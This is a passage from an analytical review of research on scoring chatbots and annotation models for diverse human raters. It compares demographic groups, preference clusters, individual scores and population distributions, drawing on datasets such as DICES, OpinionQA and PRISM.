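On the four large datasets (the first four rows), past ratings are the most informative. Profiles come next and keep over 70% of the information in the ratings. Demographics add almost no information on DICES-990 and Hatespeech-Kumar.

On OpinionQA, however, demographics beat profiles. Nearly all of the advantage comes from politics. Political ideology alone provides 0.091 nats, compared with 0.004 for race and 0.002 for sex. Ideology counts as a demographic here because people reported it about themselves, but it also summarizes their opinions. The OpinionQA result therefore supports asking people about their politics but gives little reason to group them by race or sex. Demographics and profiles also complement each other on this dataset, since a model given both did as well as one given up to 32 past ratings.

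Two clusters preserve 60% of the information in past ratings on DICES-990. For OpinionQA, the study's main text gives 51%, but its detailed results give 56%. On DICES-990, four clusters did better than giving each rater a personal profile. A likely reason is that a personal profile is a language model's single guess, whereas the clustering method tests several descriptions against a rater's ratings and picks the best fit.

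On Hatespeech-Kumar and ValuePrism, two clusters add nothing and eight keep less than half of the information. Sorensen and colleagues can't tell whether the method failed to find the right groups or whether opinions in these datasets don't divide into a few groups. The second explanation is plausible for ValuePrism, which contains thousands of distinct values.

The 60% is a share of a modest total. Always guessing the most common rating on DICES-990 is right 70.4% of the time, and the model without rater information is right 71.8% of the time. Its accuracy rises to 75.6% with two clusters and to 77.0% with up to 16 past ratings. Most of the uncertainty about any one rating therefore remains, and the 60% is not the share of variance that lies between groups.

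Clusters also outperform the best single demographic question. On Hatespeech-Kumar, four clusters provide 0.029 nats, compared with 0.010 for how important religion is to the rater. On OpinionQA, four clusters provide 0.109 nats and ideology provides 0.091. On DICES-990, two clusters provide 0.064 nats, while the best question, the rater's country, provides 0.002. The comparison favors clusters because the method assigns people to them using their ratings of similar items, and a demographic label doesn't include that information. This advantage becomes circular if an evaluator scores people on the same ratings that formed the clusters. Still, the comparison shows that a partition into very few groups can capture much of what is predictable about raters, and that grouping by a demographic question often can't.

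PRISM's results are too noisy to support either side. The study used about 8,000 comparisons from 1,400 people, and up to eight past ratings gave only 0.009 nats of information, with margins of error of about 0.005 on the losses. The profiles appear to contain more than twice as much information as the ratings they summarize. Chance is the simpler explanation, especially as two clusters seem to help and eight don't, though a summary can be easier for a model to use than raw ratings. Because of the noise, Sorensen and colleagues draw their main conclusions from the large datasets. This leaves a gap in the case for clusters, because PRISM is the only one of the six datasets that records which chatbot replies people prefer.

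### What members of a cluster share

On OpinionQA, the clusters largely match political ideology. One consists almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of self-described liberals, although the method had no data on respondents' ideology. This is reassuring, since most people would have expected that division.

The four DICES-990 clusters, by contrast, each had almost the same mix of genders, ages, ethnicities, education levels and countries. Scoring any of those demographic groups would therefore have combined people from all four clusters. With only 160 raters, a moderate link between the clusters and one demographic could have gone unnoticed, but a strong one would probably have shown.

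Judging by their descriptions, the two DICES-990 clusters seem to differ mainly in strictness. One has "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and the other a "Strong reaction to overt negativity or hate speech". The rest of the text is less helpful, because both descriptions put a speaker's intent above the impact, and one mentions "Lack of awareness of subtle forms of toxicity", which is a criticism of the raters and not a value they hold. A profile inferred from the ratings also can't reliably distinguish strict raters from careful ones. Whether the same clusters would reappear with other raters or items is a separate question.

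### Strict and lenient judges of sexism

Strictness also separates the clusters in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026), which uses a quite different method. The study clustered 348 people who had judged whether English tweets were sexist, with six raters per tweet. It described each person by three numbers: how often they answered "yes", how often they agreed with the majority of the six, and how evenly their answers divided between "yes" and "no". The rate of "yes" answers determines the evenness, so there are in effect two measures.

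The algorithm produced three clusters. The 75 most lenient raters called 22% of the tweets they rated sexist on average, a middle group of 224 called 44% sexist, and the 49 strictest called 64% sexist. Cluster membership had no significant link to gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), ethnicity had the strongest link, at 0.13, and gender was below 0.07.

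Gender doesn't separate strict from lenient judges of sexism, but the clusters reflect only how many tweets a person objects to. Men and women could object to different tweets at the same overall rate, and this analysis would not detect the difference. Each team of six also judged its own set of about 57 tweets, so a person's rate depends partly on which tweets their team received.

Mohammadi and colleagues then trained one language model per cluster to label tweets as its members would. Before training, three copies of GPT-4.1 mini with the same prompt gave identical answers on 97% of the test tweets. Describing each cluster in the prompt lowered this agreement only to 79%. After training on the clusters' labels, the three models answered "yes" to 21%, 43% and 65% of tweets, very close to the clusters' own rates. The average match with each cluster's majority rose from 60 to 80 on a 100-point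 scale that weights "yes" and "no" labels equally. The best version of the system took a vote among its three models and matched the majority of all six raters on 90.3% of tweets, compared with 72.5% for the untrained models.

Training each model further to prefer its own cluster's label on tweets where the clusters disagreed made the models exaggerate the clusters' differences. The lenient model answered "yes" to 1.5% of tweets and the strict one to 95.3%. The accuracy of the models' combined vote barely revealed the problem, falling only from 89.6% to 86.6%. On Spanish tweets, the same training gave GPT-4.1 mini its best combined score because the two extreme models canceled each other out in the vote, but the average match with the clusters dropped from 76.5 to 56.7. An evaluator who looked only at the combined vote would have chosen models that misrepresented both the strict and the lenient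 raters. The models stayed much closer to their clusters when they were also rewarded for agreement on shared labels.

The per-cluster scores are based on few people's ratings. On the English test set, the strict cluster's "majority" was one person's opinion for 57 of the 97 tweets that counted, and the lenient cluster's was one person's for 171 of 228. The researchers also didn't train models on demographic groups for comparison. The experiment supports scoring groups separately from the pooled vote, but it doesn't establish that clusters are better than demographic groups for this.

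### Moral clusters and "canceling"

An evaluator can also ask people about their values directly. In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) study reactions to "canceling", the public shaming of celebrities for behavior that people consider wrong. They recruited 57 students, activists and researchers, most of them Italian and young, to judge YouTube comments about six celebrities. Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire on five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The team clustered participants by their questionnaire answers, so these aren't preference clusters in the strict sense. But the clusters avoid circularity because the team didn't use the comment ratings to form them.

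Clustering split the participants into a group of 41 and a group of 16, and the smaller group gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. The moral scores had no significant link to gender, age, or whether someone was a student, an activist or a researcher. But in a sample of 57, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.26 to count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a weaker one.

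On a scale from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable), both clusters rated the comments 2.03 on average, but they differed on particular celebrities. The smaller cluster was harsher on comments about the television host Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 against 2.05) and more lenient on comments about the influencer Andrew Tate (1.66 against 1.78). Such gaps cancel out in the average, so an evaluator who reported one overall score per cluster would conclude that moral outlook made no difference.

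Lo and colleagues conclude that morality drives disagreement about particular celebrities more than gender does, but their averages don't clearly support this. Across the six celebrities, the average gap in unacceptability is about 0.12 points both between the two moral clusters and between men and women. Gender also has an overall effect, with women averaging 2.07 and men 1.96. One moral cluster has only 16 people, so a few unusual raters could account for much of the difference between the clusters. The study better supports the claim that values and demographics can divide the same people in different ways than the claim that values matter more.

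### Groups without a name

Clusters have a political disadvantage even if they yield better predictions. People don't know which cluster they belong to, and no organization represents it.

An earlier method, from *Voices in a Crowd* (Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas, 2024), uses clustering to look for minority perspectives without using demographics. It trains models to predict each rater's label for each text, then clusters the rater-text pairs by a model's internal representations of them. One person can contribute to several of these clusters, called "voices", so they don't divide the raters into separate groups that an evaluator could score directly.

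Vitsakis and colleagues checked the raters' politics and education after clustering to see whose views each cluster represented. With the best version of the method, on a dataset of judgments about media bias, 7 of 19 clusters differed clearly from the dataset's overall political mix, and 4 of 19 from its educational mix. In a second dataset, about global warming, one cluster was 66% Republican and half its labels came from people with higher degrees, though both groups were minorities among the raters. But most of the media-bias clusters could not be identified this way, and identifying the others required the demographic data that the method was meant to do without.

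Value profiles offer a partial answer, because each cluster comes with a description that people can read. To test whether the descriptions are meaningful, Sorensen and colleagues gave a Gemini model an item, two profiles and the two sets of ratings predicted from them, and asked it to match each profile to its ratings. It was right 80% of the time on PRISM and 90% to 96% on the other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The test was fairly easy because, for each item, the researchers picked the profiles whose predictions differed most. A Gemini model had also written the profiles. Accountability depends on whether people recognize themselves in the descriptions, and few people would volunteer to represent a group described as lacking awareness of subtle toxicity. The researchers leave the question of recognition to future work.

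The lack of a spokesperson also does limited damage. Parties and campaigns already speak for people like the members of clusters that follow ideology, as on OpinionQA. When clusters cut across demographics, as on DICES-990, organizations that represent women or an ethnic group would not have voiced the cluster's complaint either. An evaluator who finds that a chatbot frustrates a third of its users has learned something useful even if those users have never met. But outsiders cannot easily contest the finding, so the evaluator has to publish enough detail for others to check it.

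### Inferring what people did not disclose

The other serious objection is privacy. Someone who declines to state their religion or politics on a survey can't easily stop a model from inferring their values from their ratings. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that raters may not want those values exposed. The inference may also be wrong, since several sets of values can fit the same few ratings and the model may select one arbitrarily.

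Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could write their own profiles, perhaps with the help of an interview, and so decide what to reveal. They also say that clustering itself protects privacy, because one of a few descriptions shared by many people discloses less than a personal profile. That protection is limited, because each cluster's description is a profile that a model inferred from one actual rater, although no name is attached. On OpinionQA, knowing that someone belongs to the conservative cluster also reveals their politics almost as surely as asking them would.

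Exposure can harm groups as well as individuals. Vitsakis and colleagues warn that a method for finding minority perspectives in a dataset also lets a developer remove them, for instance to improve a model's overall performance. They note that it could also help someone amplify those perspectives. An evaluator can reduce the risk by publishing only cluster-level scores and deleting individual assignments, but outsiders then have less to check.

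## The case for scoring individuals or the whole distribution instead of groups

A score for a demographic group or a preference cluster averages over people who disagree. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring each rater's satisfaction separately or by comparing the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of the population's answers. Groups can still help explain the results afterwards.

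Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, object that using either demographic groups or clusters means assuming that a group's preferences stay the same across contexts. They argue that people's preferences depend heavily on context, and that raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

Scoring individuals and scoring the distribution can give very different results. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a question with two possible answers, where 51% of people prefer the first and 49% the second. A chatbot that always gives the first answer disappoints the same 49% every time, while one that gives the answers in a 51:49 ratio disappoints everyone about half the time. The proportional chatbot matches the population's distribution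 perfectly and the fixed one misses it by 49 percentage points, yet average satisfaction is about 50% with the proportional chatbot and 51% with the fixed one. Only a chatbot that adapts to each person could satisfy everyone.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about an individual from their group's average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to ratings. White raters may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white rater is.

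To find out how much group membership reveals about individuals, they used 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people from the dataset of 107,620 online comments described earlier. Their baseline was a language model with a separate output layer for each rater to predict whether that person would call a comment toxic. A second version added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. A control version had the same extra layers but assigned people to groups at random.

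Using the real groups did not significantly improve scores over the baseline or the random groups. For women, the average scores on a 100-point scale were 62.23 with no groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random groups.

The baseline had already learned from each person's own ratings, so the experiment tests whether demographics add anything to those ratings, not how useful demographics are when nothing else is known about a person. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group averages can give a reasonable first guess in that case. They also used one characteristic at a time and a broad notion of toxicity, and they expect groups to matter more for comments about the groups themselves.

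An evaluator can report that women rate a chatbot lower than men do without committing the fallacy, because that is a claim about averages. The evaluator would commit it by concluding that the chatbot serves a particular woman badly, or that a change that raises women's average rating will suit her.

### What models learn from demographics and from rater identity

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, ran a broader test with a larger language model. They combined five datasets, including DICES-350, in which earlier work had reported significant demographic effects:

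| Judgment | Texts | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-350) | 350 | 104 | 36,400 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 |

Researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict how a particular person rated a particular text. One version received only the text. Other versions also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary ID number for the rater, or both.

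When the model had been trained on other ratings by the same people, demographics improved its predictions slightly but consistently on all five tasks. Rater ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the IDs gave no substantial further gain. Neither helped noticeably when the raters were new to the model. That is expected for unfamiliar ID numbers, but if the model had learned how, say, older women with a college degree tend to rate, demographics should have helped with new raters too.

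Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using demographics to recognize individual raters. They compared raters whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data with raters who had a common combination. Demographics helped mostly with the unique raters, whose descriptions each identify one person, and gave no consistent gain for the others. The researchers conclude that the model learned very little about how demographics relate to ratings, and they caution against using such models to stand in for members of a social group, especially without examples of those members' actual ratings.

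On texts that divided the raters, the model given rater ID numbers also predicted the spread of ratings more accurately than the model given demographics or the one given only the text. A model that learns from individuals can therefore capture disagreement within a group that a demographic label hides.

These results don't rule out real differences between groups. The main score counts only whether the model picks the right rating, so if a characteristic raises the chance of an "unsafe" verdict from 30% to 35%, the best guess stays "safe" and the score doesn't change. But Sorensen and colleagues also found almost no benefit from demographics on DICES-990 with their measure of usable information, which does register such shifts. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that demographic effects on ratings may be small. All their raters were in the United States, and the four characteristics leave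 out politics and religion, which were more informative in other datasets. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite an earlier study with the opposite result, in which demographics improved predictions and rater IDs made them worse than text alone.

### Matching the population's answers

Halpern and colleagues propose a way to train and test a system without groups or rater IDs. Instead of one reward model they use several, each with a weight, and ask whether the weighted share of models that prefer a response equals the share of people who prefer it. They call this pairwise calibration. For a comparison on which 70% of people prefer response A, the error is

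$$(\text{share of models preferring A} - 0.7)^2$$

If 70% of people prefer A, a single model that always prefers A has an error of 0.09, while a set of models in which 70% of the weight favors A has an error of zero. On new prompts from four datasets, sets of two to four reward models had a lower average error than any single model could achieve. One of the datasets used existing reward models in place of human raters, and the human datasets give only rough estimates of the population's preferences. One of them has four raters per comparison, so an evenly split population would produce a two–two vote only 37.5% of the time.

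Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many populations fit the same shares of answers. Suppose people are evenly split between answers A and B on each of two questions. Half might prefer A on both questions and the other half B on both. Or half might prefer A then B, and the other half B then A. A chatbot that answers A both times satisfies half of the first population on both questions and the other half on neither, while it satisfies everyone in the second population on one question. Its distributional error is the same in both cases, so that score can't show whether the same people are dissatisfied every time.

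### The average-reward result

There is a mathematical argument for maximizing average satisfaction when a single chatbot has to serve everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) assumes that each type of user assigns every response a reward, a number for how much they value it. Under mild assumptions, only weighted sums of these rewards always give the same ranking of responses for the same preference data. The plain average is the natural choice among them because it counts everyone equally.

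Comparisons show how much more a person values one response than another, but not the overall level of that person's rewards. The response with the highest minimum reward can therefore change even when nobody's preferences do. Suppose Ann's rewards for responses A and B are 4 and 1, and Ben's are 2 and 3. A has the higher average (3 against 2) and the higher minimum (2 against 1). Adding 10 to both of Ann's rewards changes none of her choices, and A still has the higher average, but B now has the higher minimum (3 against 2). The same problem affects a worst-group score built from rewards that a model infers from comparisons, but not one that counts how often each group gets the response it prefers.

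Ordinary training on anonymous comparisons doesn't maximize the average. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, favors responses that win most often against the alternatives. They illustrate this with three equally common types of reader:

| Reader | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
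|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The short and long summaries have the highest average reward, but the method favors the medium one because it wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with each of them. Pooled comparisons record only which summary each reader chose, so they can't distinguish a few strong preferences from many weak ones.

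Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn to rank responses by average reward from anonymous comparisons alone. Knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person allows an approximate correction, because it shows how much preferences vary between people. With judgments from every type of user on every pair of responses, training can target the average exactly. In a test with three simulated user types whose preferences depended on response length, training with these fuller judgments raised a chatbot's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%.

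A developer who wants to maximize average satisfaction therefore doesn't need demographic labels, but does need some record of who gave which rating. Shirali and colleagues add that the choice of average is a social and policy question. A policymaker who wanted to give more weight to disadvantaged people would need to know who they are.

### When errors cancel

The main objection to dropping groups is that a model can match a whole population while misrepresenting everyone in it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example from earlier, the model swaps two equally sized groups' probabilities of choosing option A (0.8 and 0.2), yet its pooled error is zero.

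This is a decisive objection to using the pooled distribution alone, but individual scores catch the error. If the model draws a prediction for each person from its probabilities, the chance that it matches the person's choice is

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

With the right probabilities, the chance of a match would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a model that ignored the groups and guessed 50–50 would match half the time. Even an evaluator who didn't know the groups existed would notice that 32% is worse than guessing.

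Wu and Bodhwani's numbers are hypothetical, but similar failures occur in practice. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes work by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated survey answers could match the population's averages. But nearly half of the regression coefficients, which measure how answers vary with other characteristics, differed significantly from those for human answers, and in a third of cases the sign flipped.

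Conversely, scoring individual accuracy can miss errors in the overall distribution. A model gets the most answers right by predicting each person's most likely answer, which can make a population look more uniform than it is. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites simulated copies of survey respondents that reached 87.7% of the maximum accuracy expected given human inconsistency, but whose answers varied much less than people's. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), giving a model more information about each person improved its individual predictions on a question about immigration but made its overall distribution less accurate, as its excess of "Quite good" answers grew from 4 to 13 percentage points. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) therefore recommends modeling a population's distribution directly instead of simulating people one by one.

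The two scores still often produce similar rankings. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition that scored systems on four datasets of human judgments, both on predicting the distribution of labels and on predicting each rater's label. The two rankings were largely similar, and the top three systems all built their distributions by adding up individual predictions. One of them, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), predicted each rater's labels from examples of that rater's past labels.

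A dataset about irony was a clear exception. One system predicted distributions better than a simple baseline, with an error of 0.466 against 0.518, but got 41% of individual labels wrong, compared with the baseline's 32%. This can happen when a system predicts the right number of dissenters but the wrong people. For example, if two of five raters call a reply ironic and the system predicts that two others did, its distribution is exactly right but four of its five individual predictions are wrong.

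### What individual scores cost

Individual scores need many ratings from each person. PRISM participants rated at most 24 opening replies each, spread over 21 chatbots, so a typical participant rated a given chatbot's opening reply about once. One rating is weak evidence of how well the chatbot serves that person.

With few ratings per person, the lowest individual score is mostly due to chance. Suppose a chatbot satisfies each of 100 people 70% of the time, and each person judges ten replies. About two times in three, at least one person will be satisfied by three replies or fewer. An evaluator who reported the lowest score would wrongly conclude that the chatbot serves that person worse than the others.

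Collecting data for individual scores also conflicts with measuring the average precisely. If *m* raters give *n* ratings each, the uncertainty in the overall average depends on

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(B + \frac{W}{n}\right)$$

where *B* is the variance between different people's average ratings and *W* is the typical variance among one person's ratings. Barreto and colleagues derive an error bound with the same structure. For a fixed total number of ratings, the bound is lowest when every rating comes from a different person, which makes individual scores impossible.

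A model can predict some of the missing ratings. Barreto and colleagues train one to recognize features of responses that people may like or dislike, then estimate how much a new user cares about each. About 30 rated examples were enough for the model to adapt well to a new user, but the users were synthetic and had fixed likes and dislikes. Real people are less consistent, and an attempt to find individual reward directions in PRISM failed.

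Even precise individual scores might show only that a chatbot satisfies a tenth of its users less than 30% of the time, and a developer would still need to know what those users have in common. The evaluator can look for shared demographics or similar ratings afterwards, but then has to check any pattern on new raters, because a search through enough characteristics will turn one up by chance.

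## How much of the disagreement demographic labels account for

An evaluator who finds that a chatbot disappoints some users will probably first check whether they share an age, gender or ethnicity. How often this explains the disappointment depends on how much of the disagreement among raters follows demographic lines. Published estimates of that share range from 0.5% to about 30% of the variance in ratings. Groups differ more on some tasks than on others, but much of the range comes from what researchers count as demographics and which total variance they divide by.

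### The parts of a rating

Most of these estimates come from mixed-effects models, which are regressions that estimate a separate adjustment for each item, each person or both. A full version describes the rating that rater *i* gives item *j* as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_j + x_i\beta + b_i + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall average, and *a<sub>j</sub>* is how much higher or lower people in general rate item *j*. The term *x<sub>i</sub>*β adjusts for the rater's demographics, for example by adding 0.2 for women. The term *b<sub>i</sub>* is how much stricter or more lenient this rater is than others with the same demographics. The term *e<sub>ij</sub>* is whatever remains, including mood, carelessness and the rater's reaction to that particular item.

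Statisticians call the demographic term a fixed effect and the item and rater terms random effects. If *V* stands for the variance of each part, two measures summarize the model:

$$R^2_{\text{marginal}} = \frac{V_{\text{demographics}}}{V_{\text{total}}} \qquad R^2_{\text{conditional}} = \frac{V_{\text{demographics}} + V_{\text{items}} + V_{\text{raters}}}{V_{\text{total}}}$$

Marginal R² is the share of variance in ratings that demographics explain, if the model has no other fixed effects. Conditional R² also includes the variance explained by differences between items and between individual raters. When conditional R² is high and marginal R² is low, the model predicts ratings well only if it uses the identity of the item and the rater.

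Suppose that differences between items make up 50% of the variance, stable differences between raters 15%, and noise 35%. Demographics account for 1.5 of the 15 points that separate raters. The same data then support three quite different statements:

| Demographics as a share of | Size of the total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| all variation in ratings | 100 | 1.5% |
| disagreement about the same item | 50 | 3% |
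| stable differences between raters | 15 | 10% |

The 1.5% figure is the marginal R². It is low partly because some items are worse than others, and that variance isn't disagreement. Adding enough friendly greetings and obvious threats to double the variance between items would raise the total from 100 to 150 and lower the demographic share to 1%, even if no rater changed their mind. The 10% figure is the demographic share of the stable differences between raters. It is more useful for choosing a partition, because those differences are the most that any grouping of raters by general strictness could explain. The other 90% lies within demographic groups.

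The model gives each group one adjustment for all items, so it detects only groups that are stricter overall. If women object more to one kind of text and men to another, the difference ends up in *e<sub>ij</sub>* and looks like noise. Researchers can let a group's adjustment vary by item, but they then need many ratings from each group on each item.

### Safety ratings in DICES

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted Bayesian models of this kind to 101,286 safety verdicts that 252 raters gave on 1,340 conversations in DICES. Bayesian models give a range of plausible sizes for each effect and their probabilities.

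| Model | Marginal R² | Conditional R² |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and conversations only | 0 | 0.588 |
| Adding demographics and collection phase | 0.281 | 0.604 |
| Also letting race interact with the other factors | 0.297 | 0.604 |

The 28% of variance in the second row includes the effect of the data-collection phase as well as demographics. The first two phases covered the 990 conversations of DICES-990, and the third covered the 350 of DICES-350, which by design contain more conversations that experts had labeled unsafe. Phase had the largest effect on ratings of any factor, so much of the 28% probably reflects harsher conversations rather than the people who rated them. In another set of models, Homan and colleagues replaced phase with experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was. Marginal R² stayed between 0.27 and 0.29, but those figures also include the effect of the conversation's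 severity.

Comparing only raters who judged the same text avoids this problem. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this and corrects for statistical bias. On DICES, gender, race, age and education each explained at most 1.7% of the variation. The most that any single characteristic explained was 2.6% on POPQUORN, which contains ratings of offensive Reddit comments, and 6.2% on D3CODE, an offensiveness dataset with raters from 21 countries. These figures are far below 28%, although several characteristics together could explain more than any one of them. Overall agreement between raters was between 63% and 71%, and two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

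Adding demographics and phase barely raised the conditional R² in DICES, from 0.588 to 0.604. This is expected because even the simplest model adjusts for how strict each rater is. Demographics can help explain why some raters are stricter, but they add little once that adjustment is in the model. *Beyond Demographics* likewise found that demographics add little when a model already has rater ID numbers.

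The demographic model scored −47,374 on a standard measure of predictive fit, compared with −56,412 for the simplest model, where closer to zero is better, but missing data alone could account for a difference of this size. The measure is a sum over all ratings, and 44 of the 252 raters did not report their race. If the software left those raters out of the demographic model, as regression software normally does, that model had fewer ratings to predict. Adding the interactions with race improved the score by only about 25 more.

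The interactions still show where groups differ. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself. But South Asian women were less likely than white raters to call a conversation safe, and East Asian women were less likely than white men to call one unsafe. An evaluator who scored by race alone or gender alone could miss both patterns.

Some of the most striking interactions depend on very few people. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous, and their estimated chance of an "unsafe" verdict rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while the chance for white raters rose by 11 percentage points. Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education had about three times the odds of an "unsafe" verdict compared with white raters, but the plausible range for that odds ratio, 0.79 to 15.71, includes no difference. The age effect is hard to use because Homan and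 colleagues write in one place that older raters gave fewer "safe" verdicts and in another that they gave fewer "unsafe" ones.

A large difference between groups can account for a modest share of the variance in ratings, as one DICES conversation shows. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies with enthusiasm. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Few evaluators would dismiss a gap of 34 percentage points. If those 48 people were the whole panel, race would account for about 12% of the variance in whether they said "unsafe", and the other 88% would lie within the two groups. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so the typical gap is presumably smaller.

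### Toxicity, politeness and other judgments

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) ran the same type of regression on ten rating tasks, eight of which are shown in the table. Their model adjusts for each text but not for each rater, and they report that adding a rater adjustment changed the demographic estimates very little. The last column is calculated from their figures by removing the variance between texts.

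| Judgment | What the model knows about raters | Share of all variance | Share of disagreement about the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability (volunteers in 87 countries) | demographics | 0.5% | 1% |
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | demographics | 1.4% | 3% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | demographics | 2.9% | 4% |
| Social bias in online posts | demographics | 3.1% | 11% |
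| Toxicity of tweets | demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 10% |
| Irony | demographics | 9.1% | 11% |
| Social acceptability (mostly American raters) | demographics | 9.7% | 15% |
| Toxicity of comments from several sites | demographics, attitudes, behavior | 10.6% | 14% |

The share of variance that demographics explain depends on whether the total includes differences between texts. Among people who judged the same text, demographics explain 4% of the disagreement about offensiveness and 11% of the disagreement about social bias. When differences between texts are included, both figures are about 3%. The social-bias figure falls further because the posts in that dataset differ from one another far more than the Reddit comments do.

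The highest figure in the third column, 10.6%, isn't purely demographic, because that dataset also records raters' attitudes and habits. Hu and Collier give the range of their results as 1.4% to 10.6%, but their lowest value is 0.5%.

Chance may inflate some of these shares. POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings come from only 262 people, whose gender, race, age and education fall into 24 categories. A regression with a coefficient for each category except the four reference categories has 20 coefficients to fit. Randomly assigned labels would then explain about 20/261, or 8%, of the stable differences between raters. If those differences make up 15% of the variance, as in the worked example, random labels would account for 1.2% of the total, compared with the reported 2.9%. Chance is especially likely to inflate the share in a model without a rater term, because such a model treats 50 ratings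 from one strict person as if they came from 50 people.

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, studied judgments of whether tweets were sexist. Their model includes terms for demographics, for each tweet and for each rater. They report that demographics account for about 8% of the variance and that the content of the tweet matters most. The 8% is easy to misread, because it measures the share for demographics alone only if it is the marginal R². If it is what remains after subtracting the tweets' share, it also includes differences between individual raters and their inconsistency, and the demographic share is smaller. The study also gave more weight to ratings from people with rare combinations of characteristics, so the share would differ in the unweighted panel.

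### Why votes are different

Background information explains votes much better than it explains these judgments. In the same study, Hu and Collier found that it accounted for 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 2.9% for offensiveness, because the voting model also used people's attitudes and behavior, and political attitudes can nearly reveal how someone voted. Self-reported ideology was likewise far more informative than race or sex on OpinionQA.

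Part of the contrast again comes from what the total variance includes. Every respondent in the voting survey answered the same question, so its total includes no variance between items.

But voting differs from rating a tweet. Hu and Collier point to polarization, which has made American voters more predictable and more likely to act like other members of their groups. Parties and campaigns also tell people which side their group is on, and many voters have decided long before anyone asks them. A rater who sees a rude joke for the first time has to work out what the writer meant and how bad it is, usually without any such cue. Choosing between chatbot replies is probably even less like voting, since the choice can depend on whether a reply is long enough or answers the question. On a controversial political prompt, though, the same raters might divide much more by demographic group.

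### What PRISM can and cannot establish

PRISM doesn't allow the same decomposition because almost every reply has only one rating. Its demographic evidence concerns what people talk about and which chatbots they favor.

Kirk and colleagues grouped 70% of the opening prompts by meaning into 22 topic clusters and left the rest unassigned. For each topic, they ran a regression to predict whether a conversation was about it, based on the participant's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, and controlling for conversation type. The 11% mentioned earlier is the proportion of coefficients that were significant at the 99% level.

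The wording suggests that the 11% covers only the coefficients for identity, but the description of the method also lists conversation type among the coefficients of interest. If the 11% includes conversation type, the figure for identity alone is lower, because every topic except climate change was significantly related to conversation type.

In either case, the 11% is a count of detectable differences and does not measure their size. Suppose elections come up in 6% of one group's conversations and 4% of another's, with 4,000 conversations in each group. That difference would normally pass the 99% test, but group membership would explain only 0.2% of the variance in whether a conversation is about elections.

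Other results from the same study suggest a lot of overlap in what different demographic groups ask about. Kirk and colleagues found that 84% of small neighborhoods of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. One neighborhood, around "Does God exist?", contained seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People still disagreed about the replies when the prompt was the same, so differences in topic can't explain all the disagreement in PRISM.

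Chatbot rankings are no better as a measure of demographic influence. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each one beat the others in the same participant's ratings. To limit the effect of topic, they used participants with equal numbers of each type of conversation. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. Topic also affected the rankings, with Zephyr 7B doing well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, and Claude 2 doing the reverse. Because the leading models were nearly tied, the number of places a model moves doesn't indicate how much of the variance region explains.

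Kirk and colleagues report that a reply's length, its formatting, and whether the chatbot refused to answer explain little of the variation in PRISM's scores (R² = 0.06). This figure does not measure how much demographics explain.

### Studies in which demographics help prediction

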